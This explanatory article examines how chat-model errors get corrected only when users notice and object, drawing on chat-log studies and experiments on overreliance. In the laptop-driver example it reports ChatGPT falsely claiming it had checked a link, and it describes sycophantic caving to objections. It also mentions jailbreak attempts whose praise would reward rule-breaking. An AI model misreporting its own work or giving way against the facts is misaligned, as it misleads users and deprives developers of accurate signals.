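# User feedback as the only way a chat model's errors get corrected, and where it fails

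## One-shot answers and the steps by which a user gets an error fixed

Chat models such as ChatGPT build a reply piece by piece from text that is statistically likely to come next, and a false statement can read as fluently as a true one. Developers can have software check a reply before anyone reads it, for instance by searching the web or running code the model has written. Without such a check, an error gets corrected only if the user notices it, objects or asks again, and gets a better answer.

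Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, reproduces a conversation of this kind from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The user wanted Acer's driver page for a particular laptop. ChatGPT supplied one wrong link after another. One contained Acer's domain name, the code for Japan and a product number, so it looked just like a real address.

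A user who gets such a link can leave the chat and look for the page alone. The user can also ask again in other words, perhaps adding the country or the exact model, without mentioning that the link was wrong, which is *rephrasing*. A third option is an *objection*, a message saying or implying that the previous answer is wrong. The laptop owner objected and asked for the Japanese site, received an apology and another bad link, objected again and gave up. ChatGPT replied with another apology and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, though Erdal points out that it had never checked anything. Users can discover a dead link by clicking it, but a wrong date or dose looks the same as a right one.

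An *empty objection* gives no reason and no alternative ("Are you sure?"), while an *informative objection* identifies what is wrong or supplies the right answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) made similar distinctions in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, where they sorted user messages from real chats into categories that included rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, and pointing out an error without one. They classed "Are you sure?" as a request for clarification, although it casts doubt on the answer and works as an empty objection. They separated rephrasing from the other categories because the user makes no use of the conversation so far and asks as if the chat were starting again.

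They also left out a category from an earlier scheme, for users who ignore an error and carry on. Nobody can find these cases in a transcript without already knowing which answers were wrong. They are *unchallenged errors*, wrong answers to which the user never objects. The user may have missed the error, noticed it and left, or only rephrased the request. *Overreliance* is narrower and means accepting a wrong AI answer.

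### Where one-shot answers still occur

A *one-shot answer* is a reply that the user sees before the model, a tool or a second reader has checked it. (The term is unrelated to "one-shot prompting", which means putting a single worked example in the prompt.) When ChatGPT came out in 2022, essentially all its answers were one-shot. By late 2026, whether an answer is one-shot depends largely on the setting.

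In early December 2026, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed five thinking levels. Instant is for quick answers to everyday questions. At Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, the model spends more time working through a problem before it answers, which gives it a chance to catch its own mistakes. Plus subscribers get Medium and High, and the two highest levels require more expensive plans. People on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan get Instant and can select Think for harder questions.

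Instant is therefore the nearest thing to a one-shot mode in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not specify there whether an Instant reply may draw on a web search, so it is hard to tell how near. Whether a hard question gets more than an instant reply has also changed over time. In June 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described Instant as the default for all logged-in users, inside a system that switched modes automatically. In October OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers that Instant would not move to a higher level by itself for complex requests, even if they typed "think harder". A subscriber who typed that after a doubtful answer therefore got a second answer at the same level. OpenAI had removed the sentence from the page by December, but Plus and Pro subscribers on the web still lacked the setting that lets Business customers have extra thinking added automatically.

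Since September 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT Voice has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or to reason through a harder question. A spoken reply given without either step is one-shot. The number of such replies is unknown. OpenAI reported in July that more than 150 million people a week used Voice, Dictation and similar features, but that figure includes people who dictate a question and may well read the answer. For Voice, too, OpenAI advises users to check important information.

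A change of 7 October makes the definition even less clear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings later. A reader may therefore see the opening lines before the model has finished checking, and one who stops there has had something close to a one-shot answer.

The clearest case of one-shot answers outside a chat window is a program that sends one request to a model and displays the response. Every answer in such a product is one-shot unless the developer has turned on reasoning, added a search tool or had a second model review the text.

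Fast modes have become more accurate. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated (invented) claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. Both figures are relative, so we can't tell from them how many errors remain. The second figure also covers only conversations in which someone noticed a problem.

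### How people repair their talk

People often make errors in conversation and usually fix them without fuss. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used recordings of everyday talk to describe how they do this. They preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because people also repair problems that aren't errors, such as when they search for a forgotten name, and leave many audible errors unrepaired. In one recording, a saleswoman praises a perfume "which is the newest fragrances", and the customer answers "Uh huh" without correcting her.

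The main distinction in "The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation" (1977) is between the person who starts a repair and the person who completes it. Either the speaker who made the error or the listener can do each of these, which gives four combinations. Most of them have a counterpart in a chat with a model.

| Who starts | Who completes | Example from the recordings | Counterpart in a one-shot chat |
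|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A speaker mentions terra cotta floors, pauses, and changes it to terrazzo | None within the reply |
| Speaker | Hearer | A speaker cannot recall a first name and the hearer supplies it | The model asks for a missing detail and the user gives it |
| Hearer | Speaker | "Wait-er?" gets the reply "Waitress, sorry" | The user objects and the model produces a new answer |
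| Hearer | Hearer | A hearer replaces "playing around" with "fooling around" | The user supplies the right answer |

The four are far from equally frequent. Schegloff and colleagues give no counts, but they say self-correction is "vastly more common" than correction by others and explain in detail why. The speaker gets the first chances to make a repair, either by breaking off mid-sentence and starting again or by adding a fix in the short pause after the sentence ends. The hearer's turn comes next, and then the speaker gets another chance. Nearly all repairs begin within these three turns.

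Hearers also give speakers a chance to correct themselves. They seldom interrupt to point out a problem, and they often leave a slight gap after the speaker finishes. When they do step in, they mostly just signal the problem with a "Huh?", a "Who?" or a repetition of the doubtful word, and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they know the answer. In one recording, someone says it is about three o'clock. The hearer asks what time it is, hears "three" again, and says only "I thought it was earlier". The first speaker then says, "Oh, two. Sorry."

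Hearers do sometimes correct a speaker directly, but they usually soften the correction ("Quail, I think") or make it as a joke. A hearer who has understood well enough to correct the speaker has also understood well enough to carry on, and hearers overwhelmingly do. The "preference" in the paper's title refers to this ordering of turns and chances to correct, not to what people want.

### What changes when the speaker is a model

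In conversation, speakers most often correct their own errors mid-sentence or in the pause just afterwards. A model in one-shot chat has neither chance because it delivers its reply whole, so the first opportunity for correction is the user's turn. The model could still fix an error in its next reply, but only if the user writes again. Models that reason before answering regain the early chances, since the working before the answer leaves room for *self-correction*, in which a model finds and fixes its own error without new information from outside.

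Correcting the model thus falls to the user, who is in the listener's position, and in human conversation listeners correct errors less often than the speakers who made them. If users keep their conversational habits when they type, many will let an error pass even when they have seen it. That is a conjecture, since Schegloff and colleagues studied people talking to people, and a user may feel freer to contradict a machine than a friend. They did note an apparent exception, on thinner evidence than the rest. Adults seem to correct children quite often, and the same may hold for anyone not yet competent in some domain. A chat model would fit that description, but a parent expects the corrections to become unnecessary, and a user can expect that only if the developer later uses them to improve the model.

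Whether an objection can work also depends on whether the speaker has the right answer. The man who said "waiter" knew that he meant a waitress, so a questioning repetition was enough. Most of the repairs in the 1977 recordings concern what a speaker meant to say, on which the speaker is the authority. By contrast, a model that makes a factual error may have no right answer to fall back on. Pointing out the error then produces a different answer, which may be just as wrong, as the laptop owner found. An informative objection helps more, but a user who already knew the right answer often had little need to ask.

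When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it wrote that the conversational format makes it possible for the model to answer follow-up questions, "admit its mistakes" and challenge incorrect premises (OpenAI, 2022). MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3* (2022), published the same day, says in its summary that the model makes things up but can also admit when it is wrong. Admitting an error is only part of fixing it, though, and in the published excerpt ChatGPT apologised to the laptop owner after each complaint but never produced the right page.

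OpenAI warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why they were hard to remove. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred replies, had no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Example answers written by people misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on the model's knowledge and the writers could only go by their own. OpenAI added that the model might claim not to know an answer but respond correctly when the question was slightly rephrased, and that its models usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when they should have asked.

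One of the sample chats in the launch post contains a mistake by ChatGPT that goes unchallenged. A user pastes in code and asks why an error in it never surfaces. ChatGPT suggests that the program never closes a certain channel, which parts of the program use to pass values to one another. But the second statement in the pasted code tells the program to close that channel when the function ends. The sample ends with ChatGPT asking for more details and no reply from the user.

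OpenAI also invited users to report bad outputs through the interface. A rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, is *explicit feedback*. *Implicit feedback* is approval or dissatisfaction that a developer infers from what the user writes next. Each can serve as a *correction channel*, any route by which someone can find and fix an error in an answer, but a thumbs-down by itself doesn't change the answer on the screen.

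### Three steps, multiplied

For an objection to fix an error, three things have to happen in order, and the share of errors that get through all of them is a product:

share of errors fixed = P(user notices) × P(user objects, having noticed) × P(model repairs, given the objection)

The last factor is the *repair rate*, written c, which is the share of wrong answers the model corrects after a user objects to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users notice 30% of errors, object to half of those, and get a right answer 80% of the time when they object. Then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. Out of 100 errors, users notice 30 and object to 15, and the model repairs 12. Of the 88 that remain, users missed 70, noticed 15 but didn't object, and objected to 3 that the model failed to repair.

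Suppose a chat model makes 100 errors. Users notice 30 of them and object to half of those, and the model repairs 80% of the errors they object to, so only 12 get fixed. Raising the repair rate to 100% would fix three more. If users objected to every error they noticed, the total would rise to 24. If they instead noticed every error but still objected to half, it would rise to 40. Other numbers could rank these improvements differently, so each factor needs measuring.

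The multiplication is exact only if all three probabilities refer to the same errors, users and model. With figures from separate studies, the result is only an estimate. Users may notice mostly the glaring errors, and a model may repair those more readily than subtle ones, so a repair rate measured by objecting to every wrong answer in a test set could be too low for real use. The formula also covers only one round of objection. If the repair fails, the user has to notice that the new answer is wrong too, and the steps begin again. The formula also leaves out users who rephrase the question or find the right page on their own.

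A larger omission is that users sometimes object to right answers, and the model may then give way. The *caving rate*, k, is the share of right answers that become wrong after an objection. One cause of caving is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the invented example, losing twelve right answers this way would cancel the whole gain.

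## How often users object, and what their silence shows

Most of what researchers know about objections comes from chat logs, which record only what users typed. If someone has marked the wrong answers in a log, researchers can calculate the share that drew an objection, but they can't separate how often users noticed an error from how often they objected once they noticed. Most studies count complaints without counting errors.

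### What users write back

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort feedback into five categories, four negative and one positive. To see how common each is, one of the researchers read the first 300 chats with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Of the 223 chats that were in English and not offensive, 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces in total.

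| Category | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The near-identical examples suggest that rephrasing and correcting are hard to tell apart. When a second annotator reviewed the first 100 chats, the two annotators chose the same category in 79% of the cases where both saw feedback.

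Only 31 of the 101 messages told the model outright that it was wrong. They came from at most 31 chats, or 14% of the 223. The clarification row probably includes some empty objections, since this scheme counts "Are you sure?" as clarification. If all 24 messages in that row expressed doubt about the answer, the maximum would rise to 25%.

A complaint doesn't always mean that the answer was wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Their scheme counts this as pointing out an error and correcting it, though the recipe may have been good. They extracted negative feedback from real chats and used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece held a usable lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. It classified 47.9% as holding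 one, and a human reviewer who checked 165 of its classifications judged 86.1% of them correct. The rest of the feedback isn't all personal taste, because a bare "that's wrong" could fail the test even when the user was right. Still, treating every complaint in a log as a detected error overcounts errors.

Users can raise an obvious error in several ways. Erdal studied 24 WildChat conversations in which the user recognised a false statement and pursued it over several messages. Some users contradicted the model from their own knowledge, bluntly or more gently. Some tested it with a question whose answer they already knew. Others suggested an explanation for the error, such as hallucination or deliberate deception, and asked the model to confirm it. Some complained, including a laptop owner who had hoped a robot would make life easier.

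As objections, contradictions are often informative, but complaints may be empty. Test questions are the hardest to recognise in a log because they read like any other question, and a researcher counting objections could easily miss them. Erdal found the conversations by searching for users' reports of trouble and for runs of apologies from the chatbot, so the 24 cases can't show how often people object.

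### Most chats stop after one answer

Users can only leave feedback in a chat log by sending a second message, and most never send one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed chats with a single question and answer from the million in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which left 334,319, so about 67% ended after the first answer. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled 100,000 English-language WildChat chats from 2023 and 2024 to study failures, and 63% of them ended after the first answer.

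The upper limits of 14% and 25% fall to about 5% and 8% when all chats are counted, including those that ended immediately. These figures are rough because the first 300 chats in a file aren't a random sample. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that people in the LMSYS collection came to compare models. They may complain more than someone with a job to finish, or they may complain less because they can just ask the next model.

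Liu and colleagues found much more feedback in longer chats. They used the same five categories to label every user message after the first in 74 chats from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. The table shows how many of the labelled messages contained feedback.

| Source | Second message | Third | Fourth | Fifth and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 43 of 74 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 17 | 24 of 25 |
| WildChat | 30 of 34 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 29 | 85 of 86 |

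In the WildChat sample, 92% of follow-up messages were labelled as feedback, but neither this sample nor the LMSYS one is a good basis for generalising. The LMSYS chats came from the set in which Don-Yehiya's group had already found feedback. Liu and colleagues picked the WildChat chats at random, but all 34 had at least two user messages, so the sample leaves out the majority of chats, which end after one answer. Nearly half of the labelled WildChat messages came from the fifth turn or later, which gives a few long conversations a lot of weight.

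The definition of feedback is also broad. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts, because it implies that the first plot fell short of what the user wanted. That is reasonable for finding ways to improve a model, but few people would call the unlabelled plot an error.

Hand-labelling is slow, so larger studies use a model to find feedback, but the models have been poor at it. Using Liu and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 35.9% of the feedback in the fully labelled chats, and 61.1% of what it flagged was feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' earlier extractor, built on the model Mixtral, found 58 of the 101 hand-labelled cases and wrongly flagged 76 other passages. It flagged feedback in 34% of the longer chats in the whole LMSYS collection, almost exactly the share in the hand-labelled sample. Given its many misses and false alarms, the match doesn't show that it flagged the right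 chats.

More recent data also leave out people who stop at the first answer. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January, all with several exchanges. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first and moving on. In those conversations, users were 5.6 times as likely as in the rest to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context. But users can also build on a reply without objecting to it, for example by asking for a longer version of a draft they like.

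Users checked Claude's work less when it produced something that looked finished, such as a document, an app or code. The share of conversations in which they checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share in which they questioned the reasoning was 3.1 points lower. A polished look may make users less careful, but Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in such tasks, or that users test the product outside the chat.

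### Complaints set against failures

Calculating how often users object to errors requires a count of the errors. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 pieces of negative feedback in the same sample. Even if each piece concerned a different error, users objected to at most 23% of the errors. That chatbot was far cruder than those in use now, and its users may have expected little of it.

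Potts and Sudhof made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it labelled 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. In 12% of these the failure was visible, meaning the user gave an overt sign of trouble. Another 9% were mixed, and in 79% the user gave no such sign, so a developer who waits for complaints would miss most failures.

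How reliable the 79% figure is as evidence depends on the labels. "Failure" covers more than false statements and includes, for example, a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. A model also produced the labels, and humans didn't check a large set of them. GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude on 94% of cases, but both used the same short summary of signals in each chat, so they could both have repeated any mistakes in it. When they used the transcripts alone, agreement fell to 86%.

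Single exchanges matter even more. A user who sends one message and leaves has no chance to react to the reply, so nearly every failure in such a chat will count as invisible. Among failures in longer chats, the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof conclude that single exchanges don't account for most of the invisible failures, but their percentages imply the opposite. Suppose that all failures in single exchanges are invisible, and let s be the share of all failures that occur there. Then

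s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.79

which gives s = 0.58. Single exchanges would hold 58% of all failures and 73% of the invisible ones (0.58 / 0.79). If some failures in single exchanges were visible after all, both shares would have to be higher still. The 50% for longer chats is therefore the better guide to how often people stay quiet when they are still in the conversation.

Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-exchange prompts. The failure rate dropped considerably. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them. It is still unknown whether users object more or less often now than in 2023.

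Another approach is to ask the users. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, had 25 college students submit ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, each with a satisfaction rating and a note on how it went. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the rating or note indicated that the student didn't get what they wanted. By that standard, 45 of 194 conversations failed. The rate was 12.0% for single exchanges and 30.0% for longer chats.

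Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, against 3.12 for successful ones. This doesn't show that following up makes things worse, since a bad first answer gives people a reason to write again. The mix of tasks probably contributes to the gap too. Students followed up in 80% of their coding chats, and 32% of those failed.

The 12.0% is the more useful figure for studying silence. It amounts to about nine conversations in which the student was let down, said so on the form, and wrote nothing more to ChatGPT. The transcripts alone would have shown a question, an answer and no complaint. The students chose which conversations to report, so the rates describe only chats they thought worth mentioning. A student who believed a false answer would have reported a success, so Ojewale and colleagues treat their seven reports of factual errors as a minimum.

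### Thumbs and tone

Developers can also draw on users' ratings and the tone of their next messages, at a scale no outsider can match. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. It labeled each exchange good, bad or unknown based on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

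The ratio varied widely by task, from above seven for self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, to 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Users can quickly spot a faulty program or a picture with the wrong contents, but small talk has few facts to get wrong.

None of this measures accuracy. An exchange counts as good when a user thanks ChatGPT for a false answer, and as neither good nor bad when a user leaves without comment. The classifier also agreed only weakly with human labels. When Chatterji and colleagues compared the two on 149 messages, Cohen's kappa was 0.14, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators, who saw the user's messages but not ChatGPT's answers, also found it hard to judge satisfaction, and their kappa with each other was only 0.20.

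Ratings are less ambiguous. Of about 60,000 answers that users rated before sending another message, 86% got a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up was 9.5 times as likely to be followed by a message the classifier labeled good as by one it labeled bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely. Users who had just given a thumbs-down often sounded satisfied in their next message, or at least neutral enough for the classifier to mislabel it as good.

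Chatterji and colleagues don't report how often people rate answers, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. The 60,000 rated answers came from a sample of one conversation in 10,000 over a year, which suggests about 600 million in total. Traffic grew that year from 451 million messages a day to 2.6 billion, so users sent between 165 billion and 960 billion messages. By this estimate, fewer than 0.4% of messages led to an answer that the user both rated and followed up. The full rate must be higher, because the sample omits people who rated an answer and then left. It would be higher still if OpenAI drew the sample from a table that was itself only a sample, as it did for the paper's main data. Even so, ratings seem rare, and the users who give them may differ from those who don't.

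Liu and colleagues found that positive feedback was scarce in the text of chats, and that in the LMSYS chats much of it came from people who were trying to get a model past its safety rules and praised it when it went along. A developer who took this praise as a sign of quality would be rewarding the model for breaking those rules.

### What a silent user may be doing

The simplest explanation for silence is that the answer was right and the user got what they needed. This may well be the most common case, since most answers to everyday questions are probably adequate. Students in the MonitrLLM pilot rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average.

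A deceived user stays silent, just as a satisfied one does. Potts and Sudhof describe a "confidence trap", in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete assurance and the user accepts it. Invented details and real-sounding sources often make the answer more convincing. In a "silent mismatch", the model answers a slightly different question from the one asked, and neither it nor the user catches the difference. In both cases the user would say, if asked, that all was well, so experiments on whether users notice errors use errors that the researchers already know about.

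Other users see the error and don't mind it. One student told Ojewale and colleagues that ChatGPT had taken some section numbers from an older edition of a text, but that this was easy to work around. Another estimated that about a tenth of a conversation with 16 follow-ups was inaccurate, but still rated it 4 out of 5. For such users, objecting isn't worth the effort, at least this time. The error may matter more to someone who later reuses the answer without knowing about it.

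A silent user may also have checked the answer elsewhere. Anthropic lists running the code, testing an app and showing a draft to a colleague, and notes that people can compare a claim with what they already know without typing anything. The error may well get fixed outside the conversation, but the model's developer gets no sign of it.

Finally, some people give up. "I felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped," one student wrote after a long coding session. Others wrote the code themselves or switched to another programming language. Potts and Sudhof call an abrupt, unexplained end a walkaway, the most common pattern among the failures they studied. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same categories, lists the signs for annotators to look for: a final reply that doesn't fully meet the need, no further message, and no natural close. A person who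 left to check the answer, or who was interrupted, would show the same signs.

Users' silence can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Asking users "Did this solve your problem?" might catch someone who was about to give up, but a user who had been deceived by a wrong answer would say yes.

### How much silence says about an answer

When no user complains about an answer, that is usually only weak evidence that the answer is right.

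In a made-up example, 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users object to 20% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. The 20% rate is close to the ceiling of 23% for the 2019 chatbot. Users then object to 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 18 of the 900 right ones. Of the 962 answers they don't object to, 80 are wrong, or 8.3%. A user's silence therefore lowers the chance that an answer is wrong only from 10% to 8.3%.

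An objection is far more informative than silence. Of the 38 answers users objected to, 20 were wrong, so an objection raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to 53%. Still, nearly half of the objections in this example are to right answers, because there are so many more right answers than wrong ones.

In general, let e be the share of answers that are wrong, w the share of wrong answers that users object to, and r the share of right answers that they object to. Then

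P(wrong, given silence) = e(1 − w) / [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong and users object to 2% of the correct ones. If users object to 50% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, the error rate among unchallenged answers falls to 5.4%. To bring it down to 1%, users would have to object to 91% of the wrong answers.

Users who leave after one answer limit what silence can show about whether answers are right. In the WildChat sample, only about 37% of conversations went beyond the first exchange. If errors in first answers are equally common whether or not the user writes again, and every user who stays objects to every error, then users object to about 37% of wrong first answers. Of the first answers that draw no objection, 6.7% are still wrong. Under these assumptions, that share can't fall through users noticing more errors or speaking up more often unless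 more of them stay past the first answer.

Silence from many users is stronger evidence that an answer is right than silence from one, provided users are more likely to object when it is wrong. If ten users receive the same answer, react independently and all say nothing, the chance that it is wrong falls from 10% to 1.4% at the original rates, which give each user a one-in-five chance of objecting to an error. Users might object that often to a dead link, but they may be no more likely to object to a plausible wrong date than to the right one. In that case w equals r, and the chance that the answer is wrong stays at 10% however many users say nothing.

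## How often people notice that an answer is wrong

Since chat logs can't show how often people notice errors, researchers plant errors in experiments and count how many people reject them.

### Doubt as a detection problem

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal from noise, such as a radiologist looking for a tumour in a scan. For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the signal is an error. The answer either contains an error or doesn't, and the reader either doubts it or accepts it, which gives four possible outcomes.

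| | The answer is wrong | The answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The user doubts it | Hit | False alarm |
| The user accepts it | Miss | Correct rejection (of the idea that something is wrong) |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the user doubts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that the user doubts. Both rates include doubts that the user never types.

The theory assumes that every answer leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. A date may look odd, or a claim may clash with something the reader remembers. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reader doubts an answer only when suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms together. To get more hits without more false alarms, the reader has to become better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The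 measure of that ability is sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a threshold for doubt midway between the two curves doubts 69% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones.

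Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A user who accepts every answer catches none of the errors, while a user who doubts every answer catches all 100 but also doubts the 900 right answers. Each user doubts the same share of wrong answers as right ones (H equals F), so their verdict on an answer doesn't change the 10% chance that it is wrong. Both are useless as checkers, though the first will suffer from the errors and the second will waste time.

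### Planted errors in reasoning problems

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems and a chatbot they had set up to give some wrong answers. The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten.

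In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could chat with GPT-4o. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It stated the wrong answers confidently. Participants were free to ignore it, and they opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems.

Participants followed 92.7% of the right answers they saw and 79.8% of the wrong ones. They therefore rejected 20.2% of wrong answers (the hit rate) and 7.3% of right ones (the false alarm rate), which gives a d′ of 0.62. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong, but were so reluctant to reject an answer that they followed about four out of five wrong ones.

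People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People using the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

The 79.8% follow rate overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because many participants would have given the planted answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It covers all problems with a faulty chatbot, including the 47.2% on which the participant never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). The high follow rate still matters for correction, whatever its cause, because users are unlikely to object to an error that agrees with their own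 hunch.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some of them only 30 seconds per problem. In a third, 450 people took part online. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each problem whether they had got it right. The d′ values below come from average rates, so they don't show differences between people.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
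|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

Given 30 seconds, participants rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. That may be chance, or some of the rejections may come from problems that people didn't finish in time. Either way, there is no sign that they could tell right answers from wrong ones that quickly.

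Incentives and feedback together more than doubled the hit rate and lowered the false alarm rate. These participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong, because a change of threshold alone would have moved both rates in the same direction. They still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers.

Rejecting a wrong answer is also easier than finding the right one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. So in about a quarter of the rejections, the person's own answer would have been wrong too if offered to the chatbot as a correction.

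### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an answer but has no better one can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how often people do this when the available advice is nearly always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent them.

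In the first experiment, participants could ask a live model, Step 3.5 Flash, the questions. In the other experiments, they saw one of three recorded answers from the same model. The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
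| 3, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4, advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% |

Participants in the fourth experiment saw the advice without asking for it, and the effect was as large as in the earlier experiments. This rules out the idea that people accept an answer only because they took the trouble to ask for it.

In the experiments that scored accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped.

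Two of the model's eighteen recorded answers, a green turtle and a white football kit, match the list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied the model every time would score about 11%, provided the coders overlooked the blue trim it added to the kit. Participants with AI scored between 7.2% and 10.5% in the three experiments, close to what they would have scored by copying every answer.

Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports this alongside a drop in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but the two results come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

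Almost all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, meaning how often people reject right answers. They show that people accepted nearly all the advice, but not whether the same people would have accepted right answers more often. Shaw and Nave mixed right and wrong answers at random, which makes that comparison possible.

### Money and feedback

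Shaw and Nave's most successful condition combined payment with feedback, so their results can't show which of the two helped. Other experiments tested payment and feedback separately.

Marcoccia and colleagues used only a financial incentive. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, every question came with a reminder of these terms. Among people with access to AI, accuracy rose from 10.5% to 16.0% and the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%. They also asked for advice on about 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3.

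The financial incentive made people a little more careful, but not nearly careful enough. Under the payment rule, participants with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for participants without it.

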